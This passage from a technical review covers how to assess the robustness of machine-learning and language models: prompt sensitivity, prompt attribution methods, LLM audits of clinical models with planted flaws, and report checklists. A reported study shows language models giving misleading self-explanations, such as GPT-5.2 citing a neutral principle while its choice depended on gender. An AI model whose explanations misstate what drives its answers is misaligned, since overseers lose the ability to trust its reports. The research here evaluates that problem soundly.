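Rauba and colleagues also test changes that should alter the answer, which reveals when a model's answers are too stable. In their medical example, changing the patient's name should not affect the recommendation, but a new cholesterol reading that moves the patient into another risk group should.

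How much of the variation is random depends on what the assessor measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, a 2026 study, divides the variation in outputs among the prompt, the choice of model and repeated sampling. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variation in originality, and repeated sampling for 11%. For fluency (in creativity tests, the number of ideas), the prompt accounted for only 4% and repeated sampling for 34%, so comparing prompts with one run each would have measured mostly noise.

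*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) gives a practical way to compare random variation with variation across wordings. It runs one wording ten times to measure the first, then runs 30 wordings with random sampling turned off to measure the second, and compares the two standard deviations. If a model refuses to answer so often that fewer than two valid replies remain, the study marks the random variation as undefined, because recording it as zero would make refusals look like perfect stability.

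### How sensitive recent models are

Romanou and colleagues applied their changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, under the most harmful change of each kind:

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
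| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The leading models of 2025 still lost accuracy when the input had typos or altered spacing. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both have successors, so these numbers may not hold for the newest models. Step-by-step reasoning hardly helped. For Claude Opus 4.5, it reduced the average loss under three word-level changes from 2.79 points to 2.38.

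Picking the most harmful change makes the losses larger than a typical user would see. But the drop in accuracy understates how many answers change. If six answers in 100 go from right to wrong and four go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by two points even though ten answers have changed.

Romanou and colleagues therefore also split the variance in correctness into a part due to differences in difficulty between questions and a part due to models answering the same question correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another. The second part was roughly half of the total for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. It includes chance variation because they ran each prompt only once. For example, if a model had a 90% chance of answering each question correctly under any wording, almost all of its variance would fall in the second part. They therefore call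 the figure an upper bound on the effect of wording. Chance probably contributed little for Claude Opus 4.5, which they ran with random sampling turned off.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that the scoring method creates much of the sensitivity that other studies report. They tested seven models with twelve instruction templates. On one science benchmark, the accuracy of Gemma 2 had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates when the score came from the probabilities of the answer options. When a second language model judged the written answers, it was 0.005. (They also report a range of 0.17 for the second method. Twelve values with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 0.035, so this is probably a slip for 0.017.)

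This is a good reason to distrust studies that match answers by rigid rules, but it doesn't show that individual answers are stable. When people graded the answers to 300 questions, only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all twelve templates. Average accuracy barely changed between templates because gains and losses cancelled out. An applicant cares about one decision, so the more relevant figure is the 27% of questions whose verdict changed, which more templates could raise but not lower.

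Scores on open-ended tasks can vary more with the wording of the prompt. In AlienBench, published in November 2026, Mistral Large 4 had a mean novelty score of 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings. Each reworded prompt had only ten responses, and the wordings are not perfectly equivalent, but a range that wide would make a score from a single prompt hard to trust.

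### Finding the parts of a prompt that matter

If the answer changes too easily, the assessor will want to know which part of the prompt is responsible. The usual approach is to adapt LIME by removing or replacing random parts of the prompt and fitting a surrogate model to the resulting changes in the answer.

A long prompt has too many words to test individually, and removing one often leaves nonsense. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) first measures the influence of whole sentences, then splits only the most influential ones into phrases or words.

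**Output measure.** A surrogate needs a number to predict. If the interface returns probabilities, the assessor can use the log probability of the original answer given the altered prompt. If it returns only text, the assessor can do as Monteiro Paes and colleagues do and score how similar the new answer is to the original, or whether one implies the other. Some of these text-only measures gave explanations similar to those from log probabilities. For the lender, the approval rate over repeated runs would be simpler.

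*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) needs fewer queries to the closed model because it uses a smaller open model to calculate the probability of the closed model's answer. The attributions therefore describe the smaller model's sensitivity, which is weak evidence about the closed model's robustness.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest using about ten altered prompts per unit and changing only a few units at a time. If each sentence is a unit, a 20-sentence prompt takes about 200 queries, or about 4,000 if the assessor runs each altered prompt 20 times to average out random variation.

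A linear surrogate takes little compute but can't represent redundancy between parts of the input. Suppose two sentences both state the applicant's income, and the model approves the application if either is present. Removing just one doesn't change the output, so testing them one at a time gives both a score of zero. A linear surrogate fitted to all four combinations of keeping or removing each sentence gives each a weight of 0.5, but it predicts an approval probability of 1.25 when both are present, and its R² is only 0.67.

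Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, handle such interactions in four steps:

1. Mask random subsets of the prompt's n units and query the model on each version.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees, an ensemble of small decision trees, to the outputs.
3. Extract from the trees the effect of each unit and each combination of units.
4. Keep the largest effects, typically about 200.

The experiments used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n queries, so a prompt of 64 sentences takes between 768 and 3,072 queries. On 1,000 fresh masks per input, the method predicted the model's output about 15% to 25% better than a linear surrogate, and it matched an earlier interaction method while using a tenth as many queries. This is the strongest of these results because it comes from held-out predictions. But the language models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the experiments used numerical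 scores that a text-only interface doesn't provide.

The evidence for text-only methods is weaker. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to recognise which prompts and responses belong together, then uses it to train a second network that picks out the influential sentences. The true attributions for free text are unknown, so the paper compares these picks with the results of other methods. For biographies written from a list of facts, the second network's top pick was among the best matches of a simple text-matching rule 71% of the time. For a text-only version of LIME, the figure was 94%.

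Text matching shows which facts reappear in the answer but doesn't show which ones caused it. Rezaee and colleagues therefore also query the model with only the selected sentences, then with those sentences removed, and check whether the target statement still appears each time. An assessor should run this check on any attribution, particularly one from their trained network, which explains a prompt without querying the model about it.

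Like LIME's weights for single words, a score based on deletion doesn't measure robustness to rewording. The sentence about income should score highly, but if the sentence about the dog scores highly, the assessor knows to vary it next.

### Testing a model's own explanation

Language models can also explain their own answers, and these explanations are easy to read but hard to verify. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test whether they help someone predict what the model will do next:

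1. A model answers a yes-or-no question about a record, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar record that differs in at most two features.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees the first answer and guesses how the model will answer for the second record, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The model answers for the second record, which shows whether each guess was right.

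They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs, drawn mostly from real datasets on health, income and business, plus a set of moral dilemmas, and averaged the results over five predictors. The "normalised gain" is the increase in accuracy divided by the largest possible increase:

(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

An explanation counts as "highly misleading" if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. All figures below are percentages.

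| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |

Explanations from all 18 models helped, with normalised gains between 11% and 37%. This directly tests what an assessor needs, because a robustness claim is itself a prediction about nearby inputs. The test works like measuring a surrogate's fidelity on fresh samples, and it doesn't require knowing the model's true reasoning or judging whether the explanation sounds convincing.

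Part of the gain has little to do with self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, the normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Predictors without an explanation also expected too many changes. For example, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 18%. The two strongest predictors gained only about five percentage points of accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. A predictor that always guesses "no change" would be a useful baseline for all of them.

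The share of highly misleading explanations is also hard to interpret, because the definition doesn't exclude cases that the predictors would have got wrong anyway. Some of the explanations are clearly misleading, though. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve.

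The normalised gain varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% on diabetes records but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse, with a gain of −30.4%.

Rare failures barely affect a predictor's average accuracy. Suppose GPT-5.2 gives a wrong answer on one related question in 1,000, for a reason that never appears in its explanations. Missing every such case would lower a predictor's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, while the 95% interval for the measured gain is 8.9 to 10.3 points. Mayne and colleagues warn that their metric may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

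An assessor can still use each explanation to design tests. If the explanation is that the model follows a rule, the assessor can write prompts that differ in other details but should get the same answer under that rule, and run each one repeatedly. Swapping the genders was one such test, and it showed that the model's answers depended on gender, which the stated principle did not mention.

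## Judging a finished robustness assessment

Readers can rarely repeat a finished assessment, so when a report lists no defects, they usually can't tell whether the model has none or the assessor missed them. One way to learn how far to trust a method is to test it on models with known defects. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) ran such a test on models trained on real patient data.

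### A blinded audit with planted flaws

The patients came from the International Stroke Trial, whose records give 25 facts about each person, such as age, blood pressure and symptoms. Liu and Yang trained four kinds of model to predict two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months. From each of these eight clean models they made three flawed copies, one for each kind of flaw:

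- The model underestimates the risk of a subgroup, such as women who have lost half of their visual field, by 1.0 in log-odds.
- The effect of an established risk factor, such as age, runs backwards.
- The risk jumps up or down by 1.0 in log-odds at an arbitrary cut-off, such as a systolic blood pressure of 159.

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). A shift of −1.0 in log-odds lowers a predicted risk of 50% to 27%, so these are large errors.

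OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without being told which had flaws. It could query the model and run code, and had to return a surrogate and a list of problems, which a program judged by rules fixed before the first run. A typical audit took 16 minutes and 12 tool calls.

The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on one logistic regression, in which the effect of visuospatial disorder (trouble judging where things are) had been reversed. This was the smallest of the planted reversals. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the evidence amounts to 23 successes on 24 models, which gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the success rate. Treating the 72 runs as independent would have given 88% to 99%.

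Liu and Yang also wrote a script to search for the three kinds of flaw, and it found all 24. None of its 45 reports failed their check, but the script used the same measures as the check and had a list of the established risk factors. The language model had no such list, but its prompt named the three kinds of flaw, so the study doesn't show what either would find if a flaw were of an unexpected kind. The study also doesn't cover flaws as small as the disc in the loan model, which contains only 0.03% of past applicants. Every planted flaw changed the predictions of at least 1% of patients.

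### Fidelity and success at finding flaws

The language model's surrogates differed from the audited models by 0.126 log-odds on average. The figure for the "analyst" was 0.186, but this was a standard 42-term surrogate fitted by least squares, and nobody used it to look for flaws. The language model's surrogates were much longer, with a median of 128 terms. In probabilities, errors of these sizes look like this:

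| Model's prediction | Surrogate 0.126 too high | Surrogate 0.186 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| 50% | 53.1% | 54.6% |

Both surrogates are close enough for most descriptive purposes, but a low average error can hide a flaw, as with the loan model's disc. Completely missing a shift of 1.0 in 6% of patients would raise a surrogate's average error by at most 0.06, which is the difference between 0.126 and 0.186.

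The results also allow a rough comparison between fidelity and success. The errors below are averages over all eight models of each kind, including the two clean ones. (An explainable boosting machine adds up a curve for each feature and a few pairwise terms.)

| Kind of model | Average error, language model | Average error, standard surrogate | Runs that found the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.010 | 0.077 | 15 of 18 |
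| Explainable boosting machine | 0.085 | 0.155 | 18 of 18 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.141 | 0.209 | 18 of 18 |
| Neural network | 0.269 | 0.302 | 18 of 18 |

The only missed flaw was in the kind of model that the language model described most accurately. This shows that high fidelity isn't enough to ensure that a flaw is found, but one miss can't establish that higher fidelity makes flaws harder to find.

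The missed reversal changed the predictions of 18% of patients by 0.58 on average. If the surrogates for that model had kept the original effect, this error alone would have raised the average for logistic regressions to about 0.013, above the reported 0.010, so they must have captured at least part of the reversal. The language model therefore probably described the effect fairly well but did not identify it as contradicting medical knowledge, a failure that no measure of fidelity would reveal.

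### False alarms

The language model reported 1,132 problems in all. A program could check 1,089 of them against the audited models, and 655 (60%) failed, although Liu and Yang had expected at most 10%. To pass, a reported step or subgroup had to shift the model's log-odds by at least 0.25 on average. After seeing the results, they sorted the failures into three groups:

- 412 described something present in the model but smaller than 0.25.
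- 79 were true for at least 5% of patients, but not on average.
- 164 did not match anything that the program could find. These are 15% of all the reports it could check.

Runs on clean models reported an average of 17.3 problems, compared with 10.0 on flawed models. The order of the reported problems was more useful than their number. In 68 of the 69 runs that found the planted flaw, it was listed first. On clean models, 21 of 24 runs reported at least one problem, but the first one passed the check in only six. Checking only the first problem on each list would therefore have caught nearly every planted flaw that the runs found and dismissed most of the false alarms on clean models.

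Whether a small step counts as a false alarm depends on the claim being assessed. Most of the 412 were steps in tree-based models, with a median size of 0.15 log-odds. A clinician may not care about a step that raises a predicted risk from 49% to 52.7%. But if the label changes at 50%, a patient right beside that step has a robustness radius of almost zero.

The definition of a false alarm matters just as much. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), an earlier study of simulated patients, reported no false alarms in 21 runs on clean networks. But it counted an effect as a false alarm only if it was at least 0.5 and occurred at one of the two places where other networks had a planted relationship.

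### The Trust Score

A long list of findings is hard to compare across models, so a single score is tempting. In August 2026, *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* proposed a "Trust Score" for explanations. It combines the framework's stability score with a measure of fidelity:

1. Take the stability score R, which equals 1 when added noise leaves the attributions unchanged.
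2. Replace the k features with the largest attributions by their average values, and call the result x_k. The fidelity at k is 1 − |f(x) − f(x_k)| / |f(x)|. Average this over several values of k to get F.
3. Compute the Trust Score, T = 0.5R + 0.5F. The weights can vary as long as they add up to 1.

The fidelity formula seems to be reversed. If the explanation has found the important features, replacing them should change the prediction a lot, which makes F low. F equals 1 when replacing them doesn't change the prediction, yet according to the framework's text, a value near 1 indicates that the features matter.

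This affects the results. The framework tested three models that predict levels of malnutrition in regions of Madagascar. The last column below recalculates each score with 1 − F in place of F:

| Model and explanation method | Stability | Fidelity as defined | Trust Score | With fidelity reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
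| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Random forest, LIME | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

LIME on the neural network falls from second place to last, while LIME on XGBoost rises from last to third. A reader who saw only the Trust Score could not detect the problem.

Even a corrected score would barely reflect the model's own robustness. For example, suppose the loan applicant at (1, 1) has the slopes as attributions, and past applicants average 1.05 on both features. Stability under small noise is 1. Replacing x₁ with its average changes the model's score from 2 to 2.1, and replacing both features changes it to 2.15, so F is about 0.94. The Trust Score is 0.97 with or without the disc.

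Experiments on trained networks support the same conclusion. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, attacked both the labels and the explanations of image classification networks. To attack an explanation, they changed an image slightly so that its attribution map would resemble another image's map. On the MNIST digits, the attack closed 22% of the distance between the maps for a normally trained network, and 34% for a network trained with adversarial examples and an extra penalty on changes in its explanations. The normally trained network therefore had more stable explanations, but its accuracy under attacks on the labels was 0%, compared with 89.4% for the other network.

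Averaging stability with fidelity also hides conflicts between them. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of two inputs on either side of a decision tree's split, where an explanation method can gain stability by explaining one of the inputs incorrectly.

### Scores for the model's own robustness

A single number can mislead even when it does measure the model. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, present a tool called AURORA that scores robustness from 0 to 100. It subtracts from 100 the average of three percentages: the success rate of attacks that aim for a chosen label, the share of predictions that change, and the relative loss of accuracy. It discounts the first two when the altered inputs are unrealistic. One classifier of network traffic received four different scores:

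| Attacks | Average over attacks | Strongest attack for each goal |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to keep inputs valid | 65 | 13 |
| Original versions | 83 | 73 |

On AURORA's own scale, these scores range from "not robust" to "very robust". The 13 is the relevant score for an attacker who has to send valid traffic. The 65 is inflated because the average includes an attack called ZOO, which changed no predictions, and adding an ineffective attack raises the score. In the bottom row, the original attacks changed up to 82% of predictions, but they used impossible inputs, and the discount reduced this to about 0.1%. Silva and colleagues present the 83 as a warning that a badly chosen test can make a model look robust.

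ZOO also did badly in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*. On a phishing dataset, an XGBoost model's accuracy, averaged over several sizes of change, was 0.98 under ZOO and 0.36 under Square Attack. ZOO estimates slopes from tiny changes to the input, but a boosted tree's score is flat almost everywhere. ZOO had 980 queries per input at each size of change, while Square Attack had 150. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps did not improve its result, so a large number of queries does not guarantee an effective search.

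### What to demand from a report

A robustness report should contain at least the following:

1. **The exact claim.** Some possible observation must be able to contradict it, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask of anyone who proposes a defence. "The model is robust" fails this test. "No change of L2 size up to 0.15 alters this applicant's decision" passes it.
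2. **The perturbation set.** The report should say which features may change, by how much and under what constraints. If the changes are random, it should state their distribution.
3. **The distance and the scaling of the features.** Results at several distances are better than one. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that 17 defended networks for CIFAR-10 images moved at least five places in a ranking when the permitted L2 distance differed from the usual one.
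4. **The access.** An assessor may have had labels, rounded scores, exact scores or the model's weights. Carlini and colleagues point out that a test with full access also covers attackers who know less, but a test by queries alone doesn't cover an attacker who obtains the weights.
5. **The number of queries.** This means individual predictions. Liu and Yang report the calls to their tool, but each call could request predictions for many inputs, so the true number is unknown.
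6. **Fidelity on fresh samples, by distance from the input.** Liu and Yang measured fidelity on patients whom the models had not seen in training, but only as an average over all of them. That is no basis for a claim about one patient's neighbourhood.
7. **The search effort.** The report should name the search methods and their settings, and say whether a larger budget found closer failures. Scionis and colleagues run several attacks and keep the smallest distance that any of them finds for each input. This is still only an upper bound.
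8. **The uncertainty.** It should cover variation between inputs, random seeds and repeated runs, without counting repeated runs on one model as independent evidence.
9. **A direct test of each conclusion.** If an explanation names a feature or a region, the report should show what happened when the assessor varied that feature or sampled that region.

The last item matters most when the explanations come from someone else because, as Günther and colleagues note, a model's supplier can manipulate its explanations.

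### Matching claims to evidence

Each kind of robustness claim needs different evidence:

| Claim | Supports it | Weakens it | Refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change of size up to r alters this input's label | A valid limit on how fast the score can change. Strong searches that find no failure give weaker support. | Larger searches keep finding closer failures, or the surrogate fits badly near the input | One input within r that has a different label |
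| At most a share p of changes drawn from D alter the label | Random samples from D that put the upper confidence limit below p | Real errors differ from D, or the upper limit is above p | A lower confidence limit above p |
| Accuracy on a new population is at least a | Correct labels from that population that put the lower confidence limit above a | The model relies on a feature whose link with the outcome may change | An upper confidence limit below a |

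Testing the third claim requires outcomes from the new population. Liu and Yang asked the language model to list unexpected relationships in the eight clean models, and it proposed 601 that were not established risk factors. Only 68 of them (11%) held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of features. More queries could have confirmed that the models used these relationships, but could not have shown which ones would hold in later patients.

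A single observation can refute a claimed robustness radius without refuting a claimed limit on the failure rate. Suppose an assessor draws 1,000 random applicants from the square of side 1 around the loan applicant, and the model declines one of them, at (1.19, 1.01). That point is 0.19 from the loan applicant, so it refutes any claimed L2 radius of 0.2 or more. But one failure in 1,000 gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.47% on the failure rate, which supports a claim that at most 0.5% of changes within the square alter the decision.
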